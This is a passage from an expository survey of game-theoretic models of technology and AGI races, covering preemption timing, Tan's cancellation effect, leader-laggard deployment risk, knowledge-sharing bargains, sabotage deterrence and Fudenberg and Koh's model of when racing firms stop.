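| **Leader's payoff** | −1.4 | 2.0 | 5.1 | 6.5 | 5.1 | 2.0 |
| **Follower's payoff** | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

A firm sure of going first would wait until year 13.9 and get 6.5. But its rival, expecting only 2, would do better to adopt just before that date. The first firm would then want to adopt a little earlier, and so on back to year 9.2, when leading is worth no more than following. Before then, each firm would rather let the other go first. Because each fears coming second, one firm adopts in year 9.2, when the cost is still 80, and gets 2, the same as the other firm, which adopts in year 23.

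This depends on the firms being free to change their plans. In an earlier model by Jennifer Reinganum, they commit to their dates in advance, and the leader keeps its advantage. The firms must also be able to react very quickly. Steg's *On Preemption in Discrete and Continuous Time* (2016) shows that if firms can move only on fixed dates, the symmetric equilibrium approaches Fudenberg and Tirole's outcome as the dates get closer together.

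### When both firms hold back

Fudenberg and Tirole also found that if the gain from going first is small enough, both firms may wait and adopt together at a late date. *Strategic Investment under Uncertainty* (Huisman, Kort and colleagues, 2004) gives numerical examples of both outcomes in a market where demand rises and falls at random. This uncertainty adds to the option value of waiting.

In their first example, entering a new market costs 100. If *Y* is the level of demand, a single seller earns 0.75*Y* a year and two sellers earn 0.5*Y* each. Under the assumed growth, volatility and discount rates, a firm without rivals would wait until *Y* reached 8.2. With two firms, one enters at 6.3 and the other at 12.3. The leader breaks even at about 5.2, so competition removes only part of the value of waiting.

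The firms can also enter together, to their mutual loss, if demand is already above the point where pre-emption starts. At a *Y* of 8, leading is worth 39, following is worth 28, and entering together is worth only 14 to each firm. Both want to lead, so both randomize, and there is a 28 percent chance that they enter together.

In the second example the firms already sell an older product. Each earns 0.25*Y* while neither has upgraded, and a firm that falls behind earns only 0.1*Y*. There are now two equilibria. In one, the firms race and the first upgrades when *Y* is about 7.0. At that point each firm's business is worth about 32, compared with 50 if neither ever upgraded. In the other, both wait until *Y* reaches 24.6, which is better for both. Huisman and Kort (1999), in *Effects of Strategic Interactions on the Option Value of Waiting*, had already pointed out that pre-emption can make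 it rational to invest at a negative net present value.

*Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds, 2000) gives another reason for holding back. In its model, investing only starts a research project, which succeeds at a constant hazard rate, and the value of the patent fluctuates. Once one firm invests, its rival has a reason to invest sooner, because the option to wait is worth less when the first firm may make the discovery. Both firms may therefore wait longer to invest than a firm without rivals would. Weeds compares them to long-distance runners who stay in a pack until one sprints. Firms are more likely to hold back when the patent's value is more volatile and to pre-empt each other when research succeeds quickly.

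Coming second can even be an advantage. In Huisman and Kort's *Strategic Investment in Technological Innovations* (2003), better technologies arrive over time, so a firm that adopts early may be stuck with an inferior technology while its rival waits for the next one.

Fear of a rival therefore does not always lead to earlier deployment. It does so most reliably when the leader gains a lot and the follower has little left to win, which is the case Tan studies.

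### A loss that drops out of the comparison

Tan applies the pre-emption game to two states that can each deploy artificial general intelligence. If the technology works safely, it is worth *V*, which grows at random around a trend. The chance that it is safe is *π* = 1 − e^(−*λτ*), where *τ* is the time spent on safety research and *λ* is the speed of learning. Deployment costs *I*. With probability 1 − *π* there is a disaster that costs each state *D*. If the follower's share of the prize is *S*, the payoffs are

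leader: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

follower: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*.

As in Fudenberg and Tirole's game, deployment comes when leading and following are worth the same. The term (1 − *π*)*D* is on both sides, so subtracting one payoff from the other removes it. What remains is a deployment trigger of

*V* = *I*/((1 − 2*S*)*π*).

The size of the disaster has no effect on it. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

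When the leader counts its own expected loss from a disaster, it breaks even at a higher threshold, *V* = (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/((1 − *S*)*π*). A planner who cared about both states would count the loss twice and wait until *V* reached (*I* + 2(1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*.

Suppose *I* is 10, the chance of safety is 90 percent and the winner takes everything. (The numbers are illustrative.) The three thresholds are then:

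| Loss *D* to each state | Deployment trigger | Leader breaks even | Planner would deploy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.1 | 11.1 | 11.1 |
| 100 | 11.1 | 22.2 | 33.3 |
| 500 | 11.1 | 66.7 | 122.2 |
| 1,000 | 11.1 | 122.2 | 233.3 |

If *D* is 100 and *V* is 20, the leader expects to lose 2 and the follower 10. Each would rather lead, so they deploy at a loss. Tan calls the range between the first two thresholds, here 11.1 to 22.2, the "suicide region".

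The region widens as *D* grows because the break-even point rises while the trigger stays where it is. The states still deploy at the same moment, but a bigger potential disaster makes that a worse decision. The gap between the trigger and the planner's threshold grows twice as fast as the region does. If *V* rises gradually to 11.1, the prize only just covers the cost of deploying, so each state is left with the whole expected loss, which is 10 if *D* is 100 and 100 if *D* is 1,000.

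If the follower gets a share of the prize, the region exists only when *D* is larger than *SI*/((1 − 2*S*)(1 − *π*)). With a 20 percent share, that is 33 in the example. (The May 2026 draft prints a condition that depends on *V*, and it reverses a sign when it defines the region's width, but its thresholds give the results here.)

Although Tan describes *V* as a random process, its growth and volatility do not appear in any of the model's thresholds. Tan compares payoffs at a single moment and leaves it to future research to value the option to wait. The model therefore shows that a state gains nothing by waiting if its rival is about to deploy, but it can't show that the option is worthless.

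### Liability and prize-sharing

Tan proposes two ways to close the region. The first is a private liability, which the leader pays if it deploys an unsafe system. Because the follower does not pay it, the liability makes leading less attractive relative to following, which raises the trigger. In a winner-takes-all race, a liability of 2*D* raises the trigger exactly to the planner's threshold. When *D* is 100, a liability of 200 raises it from 11.1 to 33.3.

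The liability has to be twice *D* because the leader's own loss no longer affects its decision, so the payment must equal both states' losses combined. If the leader did take its own loss into account, a liability of *D* would be enough.

Tan accepts that nobody could put up twice the cost of global ruin, and that nobody could collect a fine after it. Tan therefore proposes holding money in escrow or a catastrophe bond before deployment. A developer would forfeit it by deploying without an independent safety certificate, whether or not a disaster followed. This is stricter than the rule in Tan's equation, where the leader pays only with probability 1 − *π*. If an uncertified developer is certain to forfeit the money, the required sum is 2(1 − *π*)*D*, which is 20 in the example instead of 200. That is still far more than anyone could deposit if *D* is the end of civilisation, but for severe,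 survivable accidents the smaller sum makes the idea more practical than the "double liability rule" suggests. A state that expects to dominate the world might still choose to forfeit the deposit.

Prize-sharing works on the other side of the comparison. The trigger reaches the planner's threshold when the follower's share is

*S* = (1 − *π*)*D*/(*I* + 2(1 − *π*)*D*).

That share is one third if *D* is 100 and 48 percent if *D* is 1,000. Unlike liability, sharing the prize at this rate also stops the leader from deploying at an expected loss. With a one-third share and *V* at 33.3, the leader and follower both expect to break even. Under the liability rule, the leader deploys at the same value of *V* but expects to lose 10, because it would also lose 10 by following.

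With an equal split, neither state has a reason to go first, since the leader alone pays *I*. Each might wait for the other even when the planner would deploy. Tan considers this an acceptable error because the loss from delay is limited, while the loss from ruin may not be. Like the windfall clause, the plan also depends on the winner honouring the agreement.

### Testing the cancellation

*D* cancels out only if the follower faces the same disaster whatever it does. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a state can preserve the peace by not striking first. Because waiting can avoid the loss, *D* stays in the calculation, and a more destructive war is a stronger deterrent.

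But a developer that waits may also avoid the loss, if its rival waits too. Tan compares deploying now with letting the rival deploy now, and never compares either with a situation in which nobody deploys. Take the example with *V* at 20 and assume that if neither state deploys, both get zero. If both try to deploy, each has an even chance of being first. A state should then deploy only if it is sufficiently confident that its rival is about to:

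| Loss *D* to each state | Payoff from deploying alone | Payoff if only the rival deploys | Rival must be at least this likely to deploy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2 | −10 | 33% |
| 200 | −12 | −20 | 75% |
| 500 | −42 | −50 | 91% |
| 1,000 | −92 | −100 | 96% |

This is a stag hunt, and *D* matters a great deal. If the rival would otherwise have deployed at that moment, deploying always improves a state's position by 8. When the potential loss is 1,000, even a small chance that the rival would have held back outweighs this gain.

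Tan reconciles the result with the RAND report, in which restraint can be an equilibrium, by arguing that the race has already begun, so each side should take the other's acceleration as given. This amounts to assuming that *q*, the chance that the rival deploys, is 1.

Fudenberg and Tirole's reasoning is a better defence. If *V* keeps rising, it will eventually pass the break-even point, and deploying will then be worthwhile even for a state whose rival would have waited. Both states know this, so each wants to deploy just before the other, and the deployment date gets earlier until *V* is back at the trigger. This argument is valid if both states can react instantly and are certain of each other's reasoning. But the chain of reasoning gets longer as *D* grows. At a *D* of 1,000 it has to run from a value of 122 back to 11, and a little doubt on either side could break it, because near the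 end each state is accepting a loss of almost 100 only because it is sure that the other is about to do the same.

The chain also depends on safety improving very little between one state's deployment and the other's. Suppose the rival will deploy in a year, and by then research will have cut the risk from 10 to 6 percent, which in Tan's formula means a *λ* of about 0.5 a year. Deploying now gains 8 but raises the expected loss by 4 percent of *D*, so the state should let its rival win if *D* is above 200. If the rival will deploy in a month, the same reasoning gives a limit of about 1,900. As the gap shrinks to zero, the limit becomes infinite and the cancellation becomes exact. The cancellation is therefore a good approximation for rivals that can launch within days of each other, but a poor one for rivals a year apart.

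Discounting has a similar effect even if the technology gets no safer, because deploying first brings the loss forward, as in the patent race with a loss *K*. If the rival will deploy after a year on average and the discount rate is 10 percent, deploying now adds one eleventh of the expected loss, so the state should wait if *D* is above 880. If the rival will take five years on average, the threshold falls to 240.

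In all these cases, the rival acts the same whether or not the other side waits. If the rival instead responds to restraint with restraint, waiting prevents some disasters rather than just postponing them, and *D* has even more weight.

Tan also argues that the cancellation extends to any number of racers. The subtraction works for any pair, but Fudenberg and Tirole showed that their timing rule does not extend so simply to more than two firms, because leading and following need not then be worth the same. Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler find that with three firms, the race to avoid coming last can make the second adoption so early that no firm finds it worthwhile to adopt even earlier, and the first two firms adopt together.

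### Would a smaller disaster slow the race?

Tan argues that, contrary to what many people expect, a limited AI accident (a "warning shot") would not by itself persuade developers to slow down. It might raise everyone's estimate of *D*, but *D* does not affect the trigger, so the race would continue unless governments responded with liability or prize-sharing.

This treats a warning as news about how bad a disaster would be. An accident would probably also change beliefs about how likely a disaster is, which can slow the race even in Tan's model. That likelihood affects the trigger because a disaster destroys the prize. If an accident lowers the estimated chance of safety from 90 to 60 percent, the trigger in the example rises from 11.1 to 16.7, so a state with a *V* of 15 that would have deployed before the accident would now hold back.

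News about *D* alone can matter too, if each state is unsure whether the other will deploy. When *D* rises from 100 to 200, the confidence a state needs that its rival will deploy, to justify deploying its own system, rises from 33 to 75 percent. An accident that both sides see may also make each state less confident that its rival will deploy, since each has reason to think the other is reconsidering. Tan's prediction is most plausible late in a race, when both systems are ready and either side could deploy within days.

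As evidence, Tan notes that the United States and China accelerated in 2024 and 2025 while experts were warning of extinction. The acceleration is consistent with the cancellation, but it would also have happened if governments had not believed the warnings or had raised their estimates of the prize faster than their estimates of the danger.

A warning could even speed up the race. If each developer believes its own system is safer than its rival's, a larger *D* gives both a stronger reason to go first.

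## Deploying early to end a rival's dangerous attempt

In Tan's model, both states are equally likely to cause a disaster, so the model leaves out the other motive for going first, which is to forestall a more careless rival. Stafford and colleagues let the states differ in how well they understand the technology, so the laggard's attempt can be more dangerous than the leader's.

### Three levels of knowledge

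Two states each have a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, and each can see the other's. In every period, both choose at the same time whether to wait or deploy. A state can deploy any version of the technology up to its own level. For example, a state at level 2 can deploy version 2 or the weaker version 1, which it understands better.

An attempt can succeed, cause a shared disaster or fail harmlessly. The risk of disaster depends on how far below the limit of its knowledge the state deploys. It is *δ*₀ at the limit (full deployment) and a smaller *δ*₁ one level below (partial deployment). The chance of a harmless failure depends only on the version, and is *σ*₁ for version 1 and a smaller *σ*₂ for version 2. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology, so its attempts always succeed.

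If the states deploy different versions, the one with the more advanced version makes the first attempt, and the other gets a turn only if that attempt fails harmlessly. If they deploy the same version, each has an even chance of going first. A successful deployment therefore ends the race before the rival can cause a disaster.

The winner gets 0, the loser gets −*e*, and a disaster gives both −1. Enmity, *e*, is between 0 and 1, so losing is never as bad as a disaster. If the period ends without a winner or a disaster, each state below level 3 has a probability *α* of moving up a level, and the game continues. If the game never ends, each state gets −*q*, where *q* is smaller than *e*.

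Stafford and colleagues look for Markov-perfect equilibria in which both states follow the same rule and do not randomize. Any state that reaches level 3 deploys at once, and the race ends safely. The difficult choices come when the leader is at level 2 and the laggard at level 1, or both are at level 2.

### A leader that loses by waiting

Suppose enmity is 0.6, full deployment carries a 20 percent risk of disaster and partial deployment 5 percent. Version 1 fails harmlessly half the time and version 2 only 5 percent of the time. (The values fit the paper's charts, but the calculations here and below are illustrative unless the text credits them to a paper.)

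If the laggard deploys, it has a 30 percent chance of winning and a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster. A leader that waits therefore expects to lose at least 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 1, or 0.38, and it may lose more in later periods.

If the leader deploys fully, it wins 75 percent of the time and causes a disaster 20 percent of the time. The laggard gets a turn in the remaining 5 percent of cases. Even if every harmless failure by the laggard led to a disaster later, the leader's expected loss in those cases would be 0.38 + 0.5 = 0.88. Its overall expected loss is therefore at most 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.88 = 0.244, so full deployment is better than waiting.

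Partial deployment does not solve the leader's problem. It is safer but often fails, and the leader goes first only half the time because the laggard uses the same version. The expected loss is at least 0.32.

The leader would choose partial deployment if the laggard held back until it caught up. With a 25 percent chance of progress per period, the leader's expected loss would be 0.128 under partial deployment, compared with about 0.21 under full deployment. The laggard's willingness to deploy before catching up thus leads the leader to take a 20 percent risk instead of a 5 percent one.

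The leader in this example is right to think that deploying early makes the world safer, because the laggard will deploy no matter what the leader does. If the leader always waited while it was ahead, the overall chance of disaster would be 31 percent. With partial deployment it would be 23 percent, and with full deployment it is 21 percent. But if something else made the laggard hold back, the leader would choose partial deployment, and the risk would fall to 10 percent.

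### Winning and preventing a disaster

We can separate the leader's wish to win from its wish to prevent the laggard's disaster by changing the leader's payoffs while the laggard keeps deploying. In the second column below, the risk is shared but the leader doesn't mind losing, so it only wants to prevent a disaster. In the third, the risk is private and an accident gives the other state the win, so the leader has no reason to prevent the laggard's accident and only wants to win.

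| Leader's choice this period | Both motives | Only preventing a disaster | Only winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wait** | 0.485 | 0.279 | 0.272 |
| **Deploy partially** | 0.375 | 0.227 | 0.219 |
| **Deploy fully** | 0.224 | 0.214 | 0.214 |

The figures are expected losses. Either motive alone is enough to justify full deployment, but partial deployment is almost as good. With both motives, the advantage over partial deployment grows to 0.151. The leader accepts the same 20 percent risk of its own disaster in every case, but with both motives it gets two benefits in return.

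Prize-sharing addresses this problem indirectly. Even a leader that would be content to lose deploys fully if it expects the laggard to deploy, so a promise to share the prize can stop the leader only by removing the laggard's reason to deploy.

Stafford and colleagues also consider private risk and find that their two main results still hold. The chance to prevent a rival's disaster makes early deployment more attractive, but competition for the prize alone is enough to produce both results. The first result concerns efforts to make the technology safer.

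### When safer technology makes the race more dangerous

Risk compensation means taking more risk because an activity has become safer. In this model, making the most powerful version safer can lead states to deploy it when they would otherwise have waited or chosen a weaker one. These extra deployments can add more risk than the improvement removes.

The paper's main example has an enmity of 0.3 and a race that starts with a leader and a laggard. The other values are the same as above. Stafford and colleagues find that behaviour changes when the risk of full deployment passes about 17 percent and again at about 20 percent. Solving their model at several levels of risk gives:

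| Risk of each full deployment | Leader | Laggard | Both, if the laggard catches up | Overall chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Full | Full | Full | 11% |
| 16% | Full | Full | Full | 17% |
| 18% | Partial | Waits | Full | 9% |
| 20% | Partial | Waits | Full | 10% |
| 25% | Waits | Waits | Partial | 4% |

When full deployment carries a 25 percent risk, both states find it too dangerous and wait. The leader then has a 57 percent chance of mastering the technology before the laggard catches up. If engineers cut the risk of full deployment to 16 percent, both states deploy at once, and the overall chance of disaster rises from 4 to 17 percent. Cutting the risk further lowers that chance, but even at a 6 percent risk, disaster would be more likely than it was at 25 percent.

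Higher enmity makes risk compensation less of a problem, because the states are already taking the risk. At an enmity of 0.6, both states deploy fully unless the risk is above about 31 percent. Reducing the risk from 20 to 10 percent then nearly halves the overall chance of disaster, from 21 to 11 percent. At an enmity of 0.3, the same reduction raises the overall chance slightly. Even so, higher enmity never lowers the overall risk.

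Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers could sometimes do more good by making a weaker version of the technology safer, so that states choose it over the powerful one. Suppose enmity is 0.3 and full deployment carries a 20 percent risk. Lowering the risk of partial deployment from 5 to 3 percent then leads evenly matched states to switch to the weaker version, and the overall chance of disaster falls from 10 to 5 percent. But if full deployment carries a 25 percent risk, the leader would otherwise have waited, and the same reduction gives it a reason to deploy. The overall chance of disaster then rises from 3.7 to 4.9 percent.

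Stafford and colleagues give the example of fully autonomous weapons. They say that major powers had held back from these weapons partly for fear of killing civilians or escalating a crisis by mistake, and that modest safety improvements could weaken this restraint. They suggest that it may sometimes be better to delay sharing the results of safety work until the improvement is large enough to outweigh the extra deployments, but they do not conclude that researchers should avoid such work.

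### The frustrated laggard

In the patent races, a laggard slows down or quits. Here it can gamble instead, because a risky attempt may succeed before the leader's does. If the laggard caught up, it could deploy an equally powerful version that it understood better. A close race can therefore be safer than one with a clear leader.

This happens when enmity is high and the laggard's version works well enough to be worth trying. Stafford and colleagues compare the laggard to a runner who is too far behind to win fairly but close enough to win by cutting across the track. A runner much further back gives up, and one who is level with the leader has less reason to cheat.

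In the paper's chart of this result, full deployment carries an 11 percent risk and partial deployment 1 percent, version 2 fails harmlessly 75 percent of the time, and each state has only a 1 percent chance of progress per period. Suppose version 1 fails harmlessly 86 percent of the time. Up to an enmity of about 0.8, the laggard waits while the leader deploys the weaker version, and the overall chance of disaster is about 7 percent. At an enmity of 0.9, the laggard deploys too, and the chance rises to 41 percent. If the laggard then catches up, both states use version 1 with more knowledge than they need, and the chance falls back to 7 percent.

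Even a "capable" laggard can have only a 3 percent chance of winning with each attempt, and an 11 percent chance of causing a disaster. The model's restrictions keep the chance of winning below 4 percent everywhere in the chart. The laggard tries anyway because it expects to lose if it waits, and at an enmity of 0.9 losing is nearly as bad as a disaster.

When the laggard is willing to wait, catching up can make the race more dangerous. In the earlier example with an enmity of 0.3 and a full risk of 25 percent, the overall chance of disaster is 4 percent when one state leads and 9 percent when the two are level. This is because the leader waits while it is ahead, but neither state waits once they are level.

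Whether a lead is safe depends on what the laggard thinks losing would mean. Stafford and colleagues expect that Britain would not cut corners to beat the United States to a new weapon, but that Russia might. They also warn that spying could make a hopeless laggard dangerous by giving it just enough knowledge to try. Laboratory experiments can test whether people who fall behind take such risks.

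### What the results depend on

The safe third level gives both states a strong reason to wait, because whoever reaches it first can win without any risk. A real developer may never know it has reached such a level. Stafford and colleagues also solve a version in which the third level is as risky as the others, and find largely similar patterns. The similarity supports the comparisons between races more than low figures such as the 4 percent above, which depend on the third level being safe.

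Those figures also assume that the states settle on the equilibrium with the lowest overall risk. At an enmity of 0.3 and a full risk of 18 percent, there are at least two equilibria. In one, the laggard waits, the leader deploys partially and the chance of disaster is 9 percent. In the other, both deploy fully and the chance is 19 percent. The laggard deploys in the second only because the leader does, so a leader that rushes to stop the laggard from deploying can cause it to deploy. This does not happen in the example with an enmity of 0.6.

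In the model, research speed is fixed and research costs nothing, so a worried leader can't work harder to reach the safe level sooner, and a laggard can't give up to save money. If racing became expensive enough, a state might deploy just to stop paying for it. Stafford and colleagues think this would be rare, because a state can usually invest in some other source of power instead.

The model also assumes that a successful deployment ends the rival's project. That may be true of a technology that gives its owner decisive military power, but not of a commercial product, since the rival can still make its own attempt later. If the leader's success would not stop the laggard, deploying early adds the leader's risk without removing the laggard's. A leader that plans to use its new technology to shut down the rival's project is planning coercion, and it could first consider less dangerous ways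 to stop that project.

### Sharing knowledge with the laggard

A laggard may gamble because it is behind, so the leader could help it catch up. In the example with an enmity of 0.9, this would even be in the leader's interest. Its expected loss is 0.51 if it keeps its lead, mostly because of the disasters the laggard may cause, and 0.49 if it gives the laggard enough knowledge to draw level.

In the first example, with an enmity of 0.6, the same gift would raise the leader's expected loss from 0.22 to 0.45, so the leader would need something in return. The gift would also hardly reduce the danger, because states that were level would still deploy fully.

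Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, study such a bargain. The laggard stops its research into a dangerous technology, and each time the leader makes a new discovery, it shares an older one that the laggard lacks, so the gap between them stays the same. The laggard keeps learning without paying for research or repeating the leader's accidents, and the leader no longer has to worry about losing.

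Unlike the Markov-perfect equilibria above, this bargain depends on past conduct. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard restarts research, the race resumes permanently. The bargain therefore holds only if the laggard is close enough that the leader worries about its return to the race, but not so close that the laggard would rather race.

In one of the paper's examples, a researching state makes a discovery in 40 percent of periods, and one discovery in ten brings the final breakthrough. In every later period, the winner's payoff is 1 and the loser's is −4. The laggard prefers to race if it is one discovery behind, and the leader prefers to stop sharing if the gap is three or more. Both keep to the bargain only when the gap is two, a pattern Stafford and Trager call the Goldilocks effect.

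If the penalty for losing is 1 per period instead of 4, the bargain fails at every gap. The laggard would accept it, but the leader no longer fears the race enough to share. High stakes can therefore make cooperation easier, though they have the opposite effect on the choice between waiting and deploying.

Paying the laggard to stay out is simpler, but the payments may not last. While the laggard does no research, the gap grows, and eventually the leader has no reason to keep paying. If the laggard foresees this, it will resume research before then, and a leader who expects that may never start paying. Sharing knowledge avoids the problem because it keeps the laggard able to return to the race.

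Stafford and Trager's historical case is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose final text the UN General Assembly approved in June 1968. The nuclear powers offered help with civilian nuclear energy to countries that gave up nuclear weapons. The first joint American and Soviet proposals did not include this help, but several countries that could have built a bomb within a decade insisted on it. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, although about 40 could build them. Some of this restraint has other causes, such as American protection of its allies, and some research finds that civilian help makes countries more likely to pursue a bomb. The case is therefore stronger evidence that countries will demand such a bargain than that the bargain prevents proliferation.

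### Agreement and sabotage

In the first example, the leader could also promise to deploy only the weaker version if the laggard waits until it has caught up. This deal would reduce the leader's expected loss from 0.224 to 0.128 and the laggard's from 0.675 to 0.608. But the laggard could reduce its expected loss further, to 0.543, by accepting the deal and then deploying anyway.

The threat of a return to full deployment wouldn't stop a state from cheating, because once both states have made an attempt, there is only a 25 percent chance that the race is still going and the leader can punish anyone. In the bargain that Stafford and Trager study, cheating means doing research, which usually leaves time to respond. Here it means making the attempt itself, so an agreement would have to let each side see the other's preparations.

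That may be hard for AI. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out that military and civilian AI look almost the same. Inspectors would need access to so much that they could learn military and commercial secrets, so a state may refuse inspections even if it intends to comply.

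Without an agreement, a state might try to disable its rival's project. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to use preventive sabotage against any bid for sole control of superintelligence. They want to turn this threat into a stable form of deterrence, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Like the leader in the model, a state could have two motives. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists both the fear that a rival will gain a strategic advantage and the fear that it will build an AI system that pursues the wrong goals. Methods of sabotage range from cyberattacks to the destruction of data centres.

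In the first example, sabotage that reliably stopped the laggard until it caught up would lower the leader's expected loss to 0.128, the same as under the agreement. The leader should therefore prefer sabotage to full deployment if the chance that sabotage starts a war as bad as the disaster is below about 11 percent.

The laggard can also use sabotage, and it has more to gain than the leader. If each side disabled every project the other started, the race would never end and both would get −*q*. The laggard always prefers this standoff, because it expects to lose 0.675 in the race and *q* is below 0.6. The leader prefers the standoff only if *q* is below 0.224. Otherwise, the leader has a reason to protect its project or to finish before the laggard can strike. Root finds that mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium in a one-shot game between the United States and China, but adds that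 growing shared risks could make cooperation possible.

If states could credibly threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects, a state could stay safe without deploying, so the AI race would be more like the nuclear standoff that Tan contrasts it with. Critics doubt that the threat is credible. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a researcher at RAND, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. There is also no obvious level of progress at which to attack, and intelligence about a rival's progress may be too poor to justify a war. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* also says that stability depends on each side being able to see and sabotage the other's projects. *Against racing to AGI* adds that the situation could become dangerously unstable if projects were so secure that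 only missiles could stop them.

Secrecy makes small attacks harder to deter. In another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller notes that a state may not fear retaliation if it thinks nobody will trace the attack to it. Small attacks usually do less damage but can still escalate. Mueller groups the ways to prevent such attacks into protecting the project, threatening to retaliate and making peace more attractive. These methods can conflict, because protecting the project makes the rival less sure that it could stop the leader later.

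Mueller also advises the leading state not to exaggerate the future military power of AI. In the model's terms, such claims raise enmity because they make second place look worse. China might prefer to follow closely and copy American advances. It would then have little reason to attack or to gamble on a dangerous system of its own. If the leading state mistakes such a follower for a desperate rival, it may deploy early to prevent an attempt that the follower was not going to make.

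## When two racing firms stop, and what each can see of the other

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, a Bloomberg journalist asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause in building bigger AI models if every other major company paused too. Hassabis answered "I think so", but said a pause would be no use unless the whole world agreed on at least some minimum standards (New Savanna, *Hassabis on the future of AI*, 2026). At another session, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he wished the world had the five to ten years that Hassabis expected before human-level AI. Amodei thought it might take only one or two, and that nobody could slow down because "geopolitical adversaries" were building the same technology.

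Fudenberg and Koh open *Racing to Ruin* with these remarks and ask why it is so hard to stop together. They credit Amodei with saying that slower progress "would be better for the world", as does a Transformer article they cite, *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*. Transcripts from the World Economic Forum and in Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026) attribute that line to Hassabis. More importantly, Amodei was "very confident" that he and Hassabis could work things out if American firms stopped selling advanced chips to China. The rivals he worried about were states, so the two "firms" in the model may fit two countries better than two American companies, a reading Fudenberg and Koh allow for.

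It is also easy to promise a pause that nobody expects to happen, as the journalist Robert Wright pointed out at the time. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace on September 12. Eleven weeks later, there were still no new laws and no real enforcement, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026).

The two firms in the model are identical, and each advances at the same fixed speed until it stops for good. A firm earns more as its own technology advances and less as its rival's does. The hazard of a disaster that would end both firms' earnings depends on the leader's technology level, and it disappears once both firms have stopped.

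### How far the firms can go

Suppose a firm believes that its rival is about to stop. If it goes a little further alone, all its future profits rise by some percentage, but it takes a small chance of a disaster that wipes them out. It should go on as long as the percentage gain is larger than the chance of disaster. The upper limit is the first point where this is no longer true for two firms that are level. A firm that reasons like this all the way to the limit is too optimistic, because its rival keeps up and removes the advantage it expected.

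Fudenberg and Koh prove that no equilibrium goes past this limit, provided each firm sees immediately when the other stops. The proof works backwards, starting from the case where the race has reached the limit and firm B has stopped. Firm A's rival is now actually standing still, and continuing would add more danger than profit, so A stops too.

Suppose both firms are still going when they reach the limit. A knows that if it stops, B will see this and stop at once, for the reason just given. A can therefore get the payoff from a joint stop by stopping. A's best possible outcome from going on is to pull ahead while B stands still, but at the limit even that is worth less than a joint stop, so both firms stop.

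Below the limit, each firm wants to continue even if its rival stops, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Above it, each firm wants to stop if the other does, so they only have to coordinate, which they can do if each can see whether the other has stopped.

The lower limit is the point at which a firm would stop if its rival had made no progress. Fudenberg and Koh call this firm a monopolist. They assume that a rival's progress never reduces the percentage a firm gains from its own progress, so the last firm still going has at least as much reason to continue as the monopolist. The race could end earlier only if both firms stopped at the same moment, but then each would do better to continue alone after the other stopped.

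In equilibrium, the firms either stop together at the upper limit or stop at different points below it.

### A contest for market share

In one of the paper's examples, the firms compete for shares of a market. A firm's share depends on its lead, according to the formula that Emery-Xu and colleagues use for the chance of winning, where *γ* is decisiveness. If *γ* is 0, each firm gets half the market whatever it does. A firm's earnings from a given share grow at a rate *β* as its own technology advances. The hazard at level *t* is *λ*₀e^(*κt*).

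When the firms are level, a small step forward raises a firm's profits at the rate *β* + *γ*/2. The upper limit is where the hazard reaches that rate:

*t* = (1/*κ*) log((*β* + *γ*/2)/*λ*₀).

If *β* = 0.3, *κ* = 0.4 and *λ*₀ = 0.2, and the technology advances one level a year, the hazard starts at 0.2 a year and doubles about every 21 months. The upper limit is then 1.01 without rivalry (*γ* = 0) and 3.47 with *γ* = 1. The lower limit for *γ* = 1 is 1.91, the solution to 0.3 + 1/(e^*t* + 1) = 0.2e^(0.4*t*).

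With a discount rate of 10 percent a year, stopping together at each of these points has the following results:

| Both firms stop at level | Chance of disaster | Value to each firm (stopping at the start = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100 |
| 1.01 | 22% | 105 |
| 1.91 | 44% | 101 |
| 3.47 | 78% | 73 |

The firms would do best to stop together at 1.01 whatever *γ* is, because firms at the same level always split the market evenly. But with *γ* = 1, if one firm stopped there, the other would go on to 2.34 and take 79 percent of the market. Stopping first at 1.01 would be worth only 38. In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh calculate, both firms go to 3.47, although each would have been better off if neither had started.

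The limits are much closer together when a firm's progress takes less business from its rival. In another example, where better technology only lowers a firm's production costs and the hazard is constant at 0.5, the limits are 0.51 and 0.59, and the chance of disaster is 23 or 25 percent. When the contest is very decisive, with *γ* above about 1.8 in the market-share example, one firm stops early and leaves the lead to the other.

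A safer technology can also make the outcome worse. If *λ*₀ falls from 0.2 to 0.1, so that every level is half as dangerous, the upper limit rises from 3.47 to 5.20, and the chance of disaster before reaching it rises from 78 to 83 percent. If *λ*₀ doubles to 0.4, the limit falls to 1.73 and the chance of disaster to 63 percent. This is the risk compensation that Stafford and colleagues found in their race between states, though here it comes from going further rather than deploying sooner.

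### When news of a stop arrives late

Fudenberg and Koh next add a random detection lag, after which a firm learns that its rival has stopped but not when it stopped. Until then, the firm can't tell whether its rival is still racing or has stopped undetected.

Their example starts at a point where both firms would stop immediately if each could see the other stop. A year of progress raises a firm's own profits at a rate of 0.5 and lowers its rival's at a rate of 0.25. The disaster hazard is constant at 1 a year, so if the firms never stop, disaster comes after a year on average. The discount rate is again 10 percent.

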